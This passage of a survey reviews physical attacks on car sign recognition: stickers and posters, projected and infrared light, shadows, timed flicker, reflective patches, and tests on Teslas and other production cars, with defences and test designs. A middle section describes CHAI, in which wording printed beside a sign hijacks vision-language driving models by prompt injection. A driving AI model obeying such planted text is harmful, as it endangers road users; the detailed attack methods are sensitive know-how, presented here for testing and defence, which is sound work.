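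To make the detector misread the sign, the team used a different loss:

1/P + 1/(1 − V)

V is the probability of the correct label. The first term keeps P high, so that the detector still reports a sign, while the second lowers V. An extra term can raise the probability of a particular wrong label. The simulated views included blur to imitate a shaking camera and low resolution to imitate a distant sign.

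The team drove the last 30 metres towards the signs at 20 to 30 km/h. The hiding pattern worked in 96.5% of frames. Another pattern made YOLO v5 read "40" as "60" in 92.9% of the frames that the team counted for that test. On four other detectors trained on the same images, the hiding pattern worked in 71–98% of frames and the "60" pattern in 0–59%. Patterns that hide a sign seem to transfer to other detectors more easily than patterns that imitate a particular wrong sign.

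In the 2023 closed-loop study, FTE patterns on stop signs had far lower frame-level success rates than these. That study also used different detectors, training images and distances, so the type of sign may not be the only reason for the drop.

| Study | What it changed | Detector | Filmed from | Sign hidden or mislabelled outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu, Sibai and Fabry | Whole face, extreme pattern | Faster R-CNN | Not given in metres | 63% |
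| *ShapeShifter* | Face except the letters | Faster R-CNN | About 60 m | Over 99% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Whole face | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 72.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Two stickers | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 63.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stickers on 20–25% of the face | YOLO v3 | 25 m | 60–72% at 30 km/h |
| Jia and colleagues | Whole speed limit sign | YOLO v5 | 30 m | 96.5% |

These are all white-box, frame-level results on detectors that are now old. The Illinois group was wrong to suggest that adversarial signs might be only a curiosity, but right that results for a classifier are weak evidence about a detector. Stickers had a weaker effect than changes to the whole sign face in the one study that compared them directly, and no sticker test showed an effect nearly as strong as *ShapeShifter*'s.

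### Posters that detectors report as stop signs

An appearing attack has to supply all the evidence for a false sign, though it has no real sign's features to overcome. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers in two stages, first raising the detector's confidence that a box contained some object, then raising the probability that the object was a stop sign. In tests with several printed stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25–79% of frames from within 10 feet. The rate varied widely with sticker size, surroundings and camera movement.

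Distance is a particular problem for a poster, because a pattern that resembles a stop sign at 25 metres may look quite different at 5. SIB therefore put one pattern inside another. From far away, the whole 60 cm poster occupies a few pixels and acts as a single small sign. From close up, the centre alone is about that size in the image, so it carries its own pattern. When computing the patterns, SIB adjusted the whole poster when it appeared small and only the centre when it appeared large. On the road at 30 km/h, YOLO v3 detected the poster as a stop sign in 76–78% of frames.

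These posters look strange to people. Ma and colleagues instead made their disguised poster with DiffSign, a method that uses a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. The poster can hang on a nearby wall, so a road crew inspecting the real stop signs would find nothing wrong.

### Whether people would notice

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) points out that attacks on detectors need large changes for the camera to record them, and that such changes stand out on a sign with a plain, uniform face. The *ShapeShifter* researchers expected people to notice their patterns but still recognise a stop sign. They based this on their own judgement, and neither they nor the other detector studies in the table report a test on drivers.

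Zhao and colleagues partly measured how much less effective stickers become when they are made inconspicuous. They made stickers in the form of logos, letters, familiar objects and red patches that blended in with the sign. Outdoors, the red stickers hid the sign in only about 30% of frames on both YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. The other styles worked in more than half the frames on YOLO v3 and more than three quarters on Faster R-CNN.

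Another possibility, proposed by Eykholt and colleagues, is to change the sign's apparent shape with attachments around its edge. They suggested this because at long range or in poor light a camera records little more than the sign's outline, main colour and lettering. A 5 cm band around a 76 cm stop sign would cover about a quarter of its face, as much as the SIB stickers. At 40 metres, with the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, the band would be only about 2.5 pixels wide, so it could disguise the outline but couldn't hold a detailed pattern.

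Researchers could test whether an altered sign looks suspicious by showing drivers brief roadside views and asking what the sign means, then asking a road crew whether it needs attention. Drivers may read a stickered sign correctly and never report it, in which case the stickers could stay up for months.

### Models that read the words on a sign

Some driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model can describe a street, explain a sign and recommend what the car should do. It can also read any other text in view, including text that someone has put there to influence it.

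Vision-language models are likely to make much more use of a sign's wording than detectors do, which should help them with unusual signs. One of the YOLO detectors described earlier, for example, labelled a red octagon marked "KFC" as a stop sign. However, a vision-language model may also treat a printed sentence as an instruction to follow, a weakness known as prompt injection.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), turned this weakness into a physical attack. Their method searches for effective wording, collects it in a dictionary of prompts, and uses those prompts to guide a second model that designs the sign. It searches over words, whereas the sticker attacks search over pixel colours. The team tested the signs on driving, emergency drone landing, aerial object tracking and control of a real robotic vehicle. CHAI consistently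 outperformed the earlier attacks they compared it with.

A command placed beside a stop sign is a different threat from an altered stop sign. The model can describe a clean stop sign correctly and still drive on because of the command. A tester therefore has to record the model's description of the scene separately from its driving decision. If the description omits the stop sign, the failure is in recognition, but if it includes the sign and the car still doesn't stop, better sign detection won't help.

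The test also needs controls, because an extra board could distract the model or change the composition of the scene, whatever its text says. The tester should repeat each approach with no board, a blank board, a board with a harmless sentence and a board with the command. Suppose the car misses the stop in 2% of runs without a board, 10% with the harmless sentence and 40% with the command (invented figures). Only the 30-point difference between the harmless sentence and the command would then be due to what the command says. The runs without a board are essential because these models also make mistakes on ordinary signs, as the GPT-4o systems in the covering experiment did.

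The size of the lettering limits when a command can take effect. With the example camera, the word "STOP" is nearly 13 pixels tall at 40 metres. A longer command on a board of the same size might have letters 5 cm tall, which would appear that tall only at about 8 metres. A car making a normal stop would have slowed to about 16 mph by then. The command could still make the car release the brakes or set off too early after stopping, so a test that ends when the car begins to brake would miss both failures.

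A rule to ignore all text except "STOP" could make a car miss real instructions. Stop signs can have plates underneath, such as "ALL WAY" or "EXCEPT RIGHT TURN", and temporary signs at road works often give instructions in words. Testers should include these signs in the test set alongside the false commands, and record a failure if the car disregards a real instruction.

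## Testing with projected light, shadow and reflective material

A camera records the light that a sign reflects, so someone can alter the image by changing the light instead of the paint. A road crew that inspects the sign afterwards may find nothing wrong. These methods need particular conditions, such as dusk, direct sun or a camera without an infrared filter. A tester should therefore record the light level at the sign and the camera's exposure time with every result.

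### Projected patterns

A projector can add light to a sign but not remove it, and most colours projected onto red paint appear as shades of red. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected 27 colours onto a real stop sign and used the measurements to train a small network to predict the colour a camera would record. They then searched for the projection that most lowered a model's stop-sign score across many simulated views, much as RP2 does for stickers.

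Daylight limits the contrast a projector can create on a sign. If ambient light puts A lux on the sign (lux measures the light falling on a surface) and the projector adds up to P lux, the brightest area is at most (A + P)/A times as bright as an area of the same paint outside the projection. The team's projector added about 800 lux, which gives a ratio of 7.7 in a dim hall at 120 lux, 2.3 at 600 lux, and 1.04 at 18,000 lux, the team's figure for a sunny day.

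The measured results fall in the same way. These are the shares of frames in which each model missed the stop sign, using a pattern computed for that model:

| Light on the sign | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 100% | 48.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% | 7.2% |

Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN, was the most robust. It sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal silhouette alone, and projecting light onto the sign's face does little to change that silhouette.

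Sunrise or sunset on a clear day gives about 400 lux, so the attack is practical only around dusk and dawn or under very dark cloud. Shortly before sunset, at 120 lux, the team drove towards the sign at 10–15 km/h and filmed it with a phone from 18 metres to 7 metres away. Both classifiers failed in every frame, and both detectors failed in more than 77% of frames. A car travelling at about 25 mph can stop within 18 metres under normal braking. If the car had sign memory, the frames in which the detectors found the sign might have been enough to store it.

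Retraining the classifiers on digitally attacked images was the most effective defence the team tried. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.1% on LISA-CNN and to 20% on GTSRB-CNN, and lowered each classifier's ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The team didn't compute new projections against the retrained models, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. A tool that looks for small, suspiciously influential areas failed in at least 93% of cases, because the projection covers the whole sign.

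All four models are old. The closest recent evidence is a 2026 test of coloured light discs, which used a different device and is described below with the infrared attacks.

### Shadows

A shadow removes light, so a shadow attack works best in strong sun. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*Shadows can be Dangerous*, 2022) examined 400 photos and found that shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of sunlit ones, with little change in colour. They simulated a shadow by multiplying the lightness inside a triangle by a factor k, then searched for the triangle that most reduced a classifier's confidence in the correct label. The search uses the classifier's scores but doesn't need its internal parameters.

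With k at 0.43, the shadows made LISA-CNN misclassify 98% of test images and GTSRB-CNN 90%. Fainter shadows, with k at 0.7, still caused errors on 73% and 67%, respectively. The search chose a new triangle for every image, so these rates are for shadows in the worst positions.

The physical tests used only speed limit signs. Outdoors, a piece of cardboard shaded a 25 mph sign while a camera moved towards it. The classifier got all 220 frames wrong and labelled 96% of them as 35 mph, a sign that differs by only one digit. A stop sign has its own shape and colour, so a shadow may be less likely to cause an error, but the evidence for stop signs is limited to edited images.

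The shadow also moves with the sun. Zhong and colleagues simulated cardboard fixed one metre in front of eight German speed limit signs, and the resulting misreadings lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one case, the classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h for two minutes and then as 20 km/h for 46 seconds.

Shadows from trees, poles and buildings differ from the simulated triangles because their edges are blurred and they move across the sign. The sun is about half a degree wide, which blurs a shadow's edge by roughly 1 cm for every metre between the object and the sign. A branch 10 metres away therefore casts a shadow with an edge about 9 cm wide, and the shadow moves at 4 cm a minute or more. A shadow position that causes a recognition failure soon passes, though it may recur at nearly the same time on the next sunny day. A tester could film a sign every few minutes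 from morning to evening and count the failures to get an average failure rate for the day, which the attack studies lack.

Low sun is another accidental cause. When the sun is behind the sign, the sign's shaded face can be hard for a camera to pick out against the very bright sky. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* lists the GLARE dataset for detecting signs in sun glare. It would be a better starting point than edited images.

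To defend against the attack, Zhong and colleagues retrained both classifiers with a random shadow on every training image. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 59% on LISA-CNN and from 90% to 74% on GTSRB-CNN, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean signs. They tested this defense only on edited images. Another option is to remove shadows before classification, but the survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) describes an attack on shadow-removal networks.

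### Infrared light

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. It appears red, purple or magenta in the image, depending on the sensor. Takami Sato and colleagues (2024) used this to put an invisible laser patch on part of a sign. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* that the method works only on cameras without an infrared filter.

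Many cars may have cameras without an infrared filter. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, say that manufacturers often leave the filter out because it adds cost and weakens the camera's view of lane markings and dark roads. They give the Tesla Model 3 as an example.

The same team replaced the laser with an infrared lamp shining through a patterned film, at a cost of less than $50. Earlier infrared attacks could only cause some wrong label, while this one can aim for a particular label. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% over various distances, angles and light levels, and in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. "Up to" describes the best case, so the typical rate is lower. Their own detection method, which looks for infrared patterns on signs, reached an F1 score of up to 99%. (F1 combines the share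 of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.)

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested a different device on newer models. A small fan carrying infrared LEDs spins in front of the sign, and the camera records the moving lights as a solid disc or as two wedges. This works only if the exposure lasts at least one full turn of the fan. Bright daylight requires short exposures, and at 1/1000 of a second the fan would have to make 1,000 turns a second, so the team ruled out bright daylight and tested indoors and in the dark.

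With a 30 cm disc in front of a real stop sign indoors, the share of wrong frames varied enormously between models:

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small (classifier) | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base (classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| YOLO11 (detector) | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

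The classifiers in the table were trained on GTSRB and the detectors on COCO. The two-wedge pattern fooled Faster R-CNN in every frame at 20 metres. YOLO11 recovered completely at 5 metres, but a car braking normally can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 13 mph or less.

This study included a control that the RP2 sticker tests lacked. With the fan spinning and its LEDs off, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small recognised the stop sign in every image, so the light caused their errors rather than the hardware. The disc's position also affected the error rate. When the team moved the disc over the letter "S", ConvNeXt small made no errors at 5 or 10 metres but still failed in 63% of frames at 20 metres.

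The only test from a moving car took place in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h, with a 15 cm disc on a 30 km/h speed limit sign. Over five runs, the seven classifiers misclassified between 23% and 98% of frames.

An infrared filter stopped the attack when Kühr and colleagues filmed the display using the same sensor with and without it. Both classifiers failed in every frame without the filter and in none with it. This is the strongest countermeasure result for any of the light attacks, and the filter should also block infrared lasers and lamps. It may be impractical to fit to cars already on the road. It also removes night vision, which is why some manufacturers left it out.

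The team also wrote a software check that looks for a magenta fringe around overexposed areas. It caught 55–99% of attacked images, depending on the test, and falsely flagged two of about 27,000 harmless ones. The fringe depends on the sensor, so each camera model would need its own version of the check.

Neither remedy helps against visible light. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every frame from 5 to 20 metres when the team used a display with ordinary coloured LEDs. But people can see those discs, and red, green and yellow ones caused errors much less reliably.

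### Flicker timed to the camera

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row. If a lamp beside the sign changes colour too fast for people to see, different rows record different colours, and stripes appear across the sign in the image.

Guo and colleagues built such a system, GhostStripe, and tested it on a camera from the reference design of Baidu's Apollo driving system. If row v begins its exposure at time vr and stays exposed for time e, the lamp's contribution to that row is the average of its signal f:

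g(v) = (1/e) ∫ f(t) dt, from t = vr to t = vr + e

Long exposures blur the stripes. On this camera, each row starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the one above. A 76 cm stop sign 20 metres away covers about 150 rows, which the camera takes 4.6 milliseconds to scan. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second blurs each colour change over about 33 rows, leaving room for four or five stripes. At 1/250 of a second, the blur covers 133 rows, nearly the whole sign.

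Laboratory results were consistent with this. The attack reliably produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 it worked only at shorter distances, and at 1/250 it never produced that label.

The flicker must also match the camera's frame rate, or the stripes roll through the image and the label keeps changing. The lamp has to follow the sign's changing size and position in the frame, so GhostStripe tracks the approaching car. A more precise version needs a sensor attached to the car, which requires physical access.

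The team drove towards a real stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days, with the whole sign in view from 32 metres to 10 metres. These are the white-box averages:

| Flicker | Any wrong label | Most common or chosen wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random stripes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Computed stripes without timing | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, no access to the car | 81.5% | About 50% |
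| GhostStripe, sensor on the car | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

Results were similar at 20 and 30 km/h. The stripes hardly affected how accurately the detector located the sign, but they made a separate eight-layer classifier trained on GTSRB misclassify it. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen to a system that finds and names signs with one network. It also covers only one car camera.

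Ordinary LED lamps can also flicker and leave bands in an image. Random stripes almost never changed the label, so accidental flicker is probably a small risk for stop signs, at least with this classifier.

Guo and colleagues suggest cameras that expose all rows at once, or that expose them in a random order to scatter the stripes. They also suggest retraining and a second camera with different specifications, but they tested none of these defences. Their exposure results suggest that a longer exposure would help as a defence, but it blurs a moving scene, and they say driving normally requires 1/500 of a second or less. A longer exposure would also make the spinning infrared display more effective as an attack, unless the camera had an infrared filter.

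### Reflective and fluorescent patches

Road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source, so they look bright in a car's headlights. A patch can match the sign's colour by day but reflect headlights more or less strongly than the rest of the sign, so that a shape appears only at night. The driver sits close to the headlights and would also see the shape, but a road crew working in daylight might miss it.

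The same thing happens by accident when part of the surface wears out, or when someone covers damage with ordinary tape that doesn't reflect headlights. Frost and dew can also dull the surface. A daytime photo won't show any of this, so a night test should compare the sign with headlights off, dipped and on full beam. The lighting can follow Kühr and colleagues' night tests, which used real car headlights aligned to the UN standard. The simplest countermeasure is to inspect the sign at night from a car.

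In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) put transparent fluorescent ink on signs. The ink glows when an attacker shines invisible ultraviolet light on it. They report a 98.3% success rate in low light and 96.7% against five common defences. Unlike a reflective patch, the ink works only when someone switches on a lamp, so an attacker can target a single car.

### What each method needs

| Method | Light | Equipment | Aiming | Duration | What people see |
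| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | Below about 400 lux | Bright projector | Aligned with the sign | While switched on | Coloured pattern |
| Shadow | Strong sun or one strong lamp | Piece of card | Exact position for a given time | Usually minutes | Ordinary-looking shadow |
| Infrared lamp | Various levels; camera without a filter | Lamp and film, under $50 | Aligned with the sign | While switched on | No visible pattern |
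| Spinning infrared display | Indoors, dusk or night; camera without a filter | LED fan | Fixed at a chosen spot | While switched on | Faint, nearly transparent fan |
| Timed flicker | Daylight without direct sun on the sign; short exposure | Bright LEDs and a vehicle tracker | Timed to one car | One approach | Steady-looking lamp |
| Reflective patch | Darkness and headlights | Patch on the sign | None once in place | Until removed | Little by day, a shape at night |

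*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that high costs and strict lighting requirements keep optical attacks from becoming widespread. The $50 infrared lamp undermines the argument about cost. The lighting requirements are still an obstacle, but an attacker who wants to cause only one missed stop can wait for dusk.

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes filling in the affected parts of the image before classification, as a single defence against infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projections. This is easier for a small spot than for a projection that covers the whole face of the sign and leaves no clean part to work from.

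## Testing production cars

A test on a production car includes parts that researchers can't easily reproduce with a public detector, such as the manufacturer's own model, its camera and its rules for storing a sign. Wang and colleagues discovered sign memory in the most extensive test of this kind, published at a security conference in 2025. Most of the attacks they tried failed, but one car missed two of the altered stop signs in every run.

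### Thirty combinations on a rooftop

The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, which the paper calls C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both. This gave five pairs of car and sign, using a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

The team made six altered versions of each sign, one for each combination of three hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and two source models (YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN). All six were transfer attacks, because the team had no access to the models in the cars. The attacks' inventors hadn't released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and asked the inventors for advice. In the original white-box setups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE hid the sign about as often as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB did so more often (84.5% compared with 60.5%). Errors in the rebuilt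 attacks therefore probably don't explain why they failed on the cars.

The tests took place on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack on a stop sign counted as successful if the display didn't show the sign before the car passed it. The cars display a speed limit only when they are halfway past the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign counted as successful if the limit didn't appear then.

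All the cars recognised the clean signs in every run. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model hid the sign from the car, a success rate of 6.67%. Each combination gave the same result in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer attacks on research models.

None of the 18 combinations with a speed limit sign worked. These are the numbers of runs in which the attack hid the stop sign:

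| Attack | Source model | C1 | C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For stop signs alone, two of the 12 combinations worked (17%), both of them among the six tested on C2. An attacker who printed all six altered stop signs would have found two that worked on C2, without knowing anything about its software. Success again depended on the source model. RP2 worked only when the team computed it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they computed it on YOLO v5.

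Three runs are too few for a reliable rate. At 95% confidence, an attack that worked all three times could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that failed all three times could have a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably have given the same results, since no combination gave mixed results. But the three runs used the same print in similar light, so they were likely to agree anyway. The team had a practical reason to stop at three. Testing 14 signs three times already took more than two hours per car, and with 30 runs per sign the sunlight would have changed too much.

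### Which cars remember a sign

To test for sign memory, the team parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for 1 or 3 seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. The icon for a stored stop sign would stay on the display until the car passed that place, while a stored speed limit would appear as the car passed.

C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign even when it had been visible for only one second and then hidden for 60 seconds. C1 never remembered it in 18 runs.

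However, C1 may still have a memory that lasts less than 20 seconds, the shortest wait in the experiment. An approach from 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but 3.2 seconds at 35 mph. A 10-second memory, for example, would be long enough for an ordinary approach but not for a slow queue at a junction. It's also unclear why C1 loses the sign. It may delete every sign after a fixed time, or delete a sign when the camera has a clear view of the place and no longer detects a sign there.

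Sign memory should also affect misclassification attacks, which the team didn't test. If the car keeps the first label it stores, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away, but if a later label replaces the first, it has to work close to the sign.

### Why most of the attacks failed

The attacks did much worse on the cars than on research models. Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason, because it lets a single detection defeat a hiding attack.

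The stop-sign results don't fit this explanation well. If memory were the main protection, C1 should have missed more of the altered signs than C2, because C1 dropped signs from memory within 20 seconds and C2 had a lasting memory. But C1 recognized all six altered stop signs, while C2 missed two.

Memory can also explain little of the stop-sign results, because the scoring rule counted an attack on either car as defeated if the car displayed the sign even once, even if it forgot the sign a moment later. Memory probably matters more for speed limit signs, because the car has to keep the limit until it is beside the sign, which may be out of the camera's view by then. But all three cars in the speed-limit tests had sign memory, so we can't tell how many of the 18 failures, if any, were due to it.

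Chance could explain some of the pattern. If C1 and C2 were equally easy to fool, two successes among the 12 stop-sign combinations would both be on C2 about 23% of the time. If stop signs and speed limit signs were equally easy to hide, two successes among all 30 combinations would both involve stop signs about 15% of the time.

C1 and C2 may also have models with different weaknesses. The stop-sign patterns came from detectors trained on COCO, and a model trained on a manufacturer's own recordings may recognise stop signs by other features. The speed limit patterns came from detectors trained on ARTS, so they may have transferred less well. The cameras could also matter, because a camera with a different resolution or exposure records the same sticker differently.

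The detection threshold is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues speculate that C2's manufacturer may have wanted fewer false alarms, or may have adjusted the accuracy separately for each type of sign. A high threshold for stop signs would make them easier to hide without affecting speed limit signs. The paper also suggests that a long development cycle may leave a car with an older detection model.

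C2 may also have missed the two signs because the stickers covered a part of the sign it relied on. The team didn't test plain stickers of the same size in the same positions. C2 did recognise the other four altered stop signs, so it can cope with some changes to a sign's face.

Map data can't explain the failed attacks, because no map would contain temporary signs on a roof.

A variation on the memory experiment could help separate these explanations. The tester would park the car at several distances from an altered sign, uncover the sign for one second at each, and check the display. Between trials, the tester would drive past the sign to clear any memory of it. This would measure how well the car recognises the sign at each distance, without the many extra chances it gets during a slow approach. Repeating the trials with plain stickers would show how much of the effect comes from covering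 the sign.

### Speed, light and choice of cars

The low speed probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. In the earlier example of a car that needs one second to store a sign, an attack with a 90% success rate in each memory segment hid the sign in 82% of approaches at 35 mph. At 5 mph, the same formula gives about 24%, so it's impressive that two attacks worked in every run on C2. But the camera shakes more at higher speeds and its images may be blurrier, which could make a detailed pattern less effective.

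The team kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, typical of a sunny afternoon, so the results may not apply at dusk, at night or in cloudy weather. In tests on YOLO v5, Jia and colleagues found that their attacks generally worked better in sunshine than under cloud. Some of the attacks were also almost 100% successful at night from certain distances and angles.

The experiment also tested only recognition. A person drove the cars and the team recorded the displays, so it isn't known whether C2 would have run the stop sign with automatic braking switched on.

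According to the paper, the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Leaving out one brand reduces the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on the brand, and this still assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system. Only two of the tested cars recognised stop signs.

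The four models are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them further, so owners of these models can't tell whether theirs is C2, and other researchers can't check whether C2's manufacturer has fixed the problem. The team reported the two successful attacks to that manufacturer.

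### Earlier attacks on speed limit signs

Earlier researchers tested a single car model or a few cars with similar equipment. Most used speed limit signs because few cars at the time could recognise or react to stop signs.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system. The team created about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, displayed them on a television and filmed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at different angles. They ran the images through another classifier and kept only the patterns that fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it recognised the clean sign. They then chose a smaller set by hand and printed it at full size.

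The team drove past the signs several times on a test track at 30–70 km/h and read the recognition system's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, most of them on nearly every lap. Some made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which the team also counted as a success. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection, and the share among all 1,500 would probably be much lower. But the team counted an attack as a failure when the car ignored the sign completely, which would be a success in a test of hiding attacks.

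*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the best-known test of this kind. Researchers at the security company McAfee first made stickers that caused a webcam-based classifier to read a stop sign as an "added lane" sign. They didn't try these on a car because cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs. Instead, they altered a 35 mph sign with a piece of tape and tested it on two 2016 Teslas, both with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system.

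Four computed stickers made the system read 85 mph. The researchers then reduced the design to a strip of black tape about 5 cm long, which extended the middle bar of the "3", and the car still displayed 85 mph. When the driver switched on adaptive cruise control in a particular way, the car began to accelerate towards that speed, and the researchers braked well before it got there.

The tape made the "3" look a little more like an "8", so the result doesn't show that a similar strip would hide a stop sign. The elaborate pattern turned out to be unnecessary, which shows why plain stickers are a useful control. McAfee also tested a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera and found no effect, though that test was very limited.

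Jia and colleagues also showed a new car of an unnamed make their altered 40 km/h signs, with one pattern meant to hide the sign and another meant to make the car misread it. In both cases, the display didn't show "40" after the car had passed. A blank display is weak evidence of a misreading, because the car may have missed the sign. Jia's team told Wang and colleagues that it had tried each attack only once. In the later rooftop tests, FTE failed in all ten combinations.

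### False stop signs shown to Teslas

A false stop sign has to fool a car only briefly. In 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel reported tests of this in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They used what they call phantoms, which are pictures on a screen or from a projector that a car treats as real objects. They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. A projected pedestrian made the Tesla brake, and a projected road sign caused a false notification on the Mobileye.

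Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, then inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement, so that it appeared for half a second in the upper left corner. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television on a campus road while the Tesla approached on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. Unlike the rooftop tests, this experiment showed the effect on the car's movement as well as on its display.

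The accounts differ on how briefly a sign could be shown and still work. The team's project page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a WIRED article, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye, so the project page may have attributed the Mobileye figure to the Tesla. Both times are well below one second, the shortest time for which Wang and colleagues showed a sign in their memory experiment.

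The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that there was no solid sign. Nassi and colleagues think the car relied on the camera as a precaution, since ignoring everything that only the camera detects could also cause accidents. They built a program that detects whether an object is real from the camera image alone, using the object's light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth. It had a true positive rate of 99.4% in their tests, with no false positives. Tesla replied to the researchers that Autopilot requires a fully attentive driver.

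A newer method of making false stop signs uses text-to-image models. *MAGIC* (2024) describes how the attacker prompts a model for a stop sign with one or more of its usual features changed, such as the shape, colour or text. The picture may look nothing like a stop sign to a person but still contain details that a detector uses to recognise one.

Researchers showed 11 of these pictures to the windscreen camera of a Tesla Model 3, and a stop sign appeared on the display for eight of them. Some were blue, purple or green. The researchers used ordinary paper taped together and didn't adapt the pictures to the Tesla. However, they chose pictures that research detectors reported with high confidence, and Wang and colleagues say they tried each one only once. The effect was also less reliable when the distance changed, so the researchers thought it might not be an immediate danger to a fast-moving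 car. The *MAGIC* team also had practical difficulties when they tried to use such pictures in the real world.

### Billboards, logos and oversized signs

Cars also stop for pictures of stop signs that nobody designed to fool them. In April 2021, a Tesla owner found that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road without a stop sign. The cause was a large stop sign printed on a billboard, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. In his video, the car slows from 35 mph to a stop in the middle of the road.

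OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a similar case in which a Tesla slowed and stopped for the restaurant's logo. Nobody was hurt, and Burger King used the incident in an advertising campaign. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the billboard video. Neither case shows how often these errors happen, because nobody reports the billboards and logos that a car passes without braking.

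A car can also recognise a real stop sign but put it in the wrong place. *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) describes complaints from owners whose cars stopped too far back at some junctions. One owner measured the signs and found that they were just over 48 inches tall on exit ramps and 30 inches in his neighbourhood. He suspected that the car was underestimating the distance to the larger signs. In another owner's video, the car's display shows a stop sign between two parked cars, several feet before its true position.

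The geometry fits his suspicion. If a system assumes that every stop sign is 30 inches wide, it will place a 48-inch sign at 30/48 of its true distance, so a sign 40 metres away will seem 25 metres away. A car that stored this position and never corrected it would stop 15 metres too early. If the car kept updating its estimate, the error would shrink to less than 2 metres when the car was 5 metres from the sign. Tesla hasn't confirmed the cause, and Stumpf notes that other owners think the sign's size has no effect.

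By the same calculation, a small sign would cause a more dangerous error. A 24-inch sign 40 metres away would seem to be 50 metres away, so the car might brake too late. Tests should include clean signs of every standard size and record where the car places them, because a detection score doesn't measure this error.

### Signs not seen and signs not obeyed

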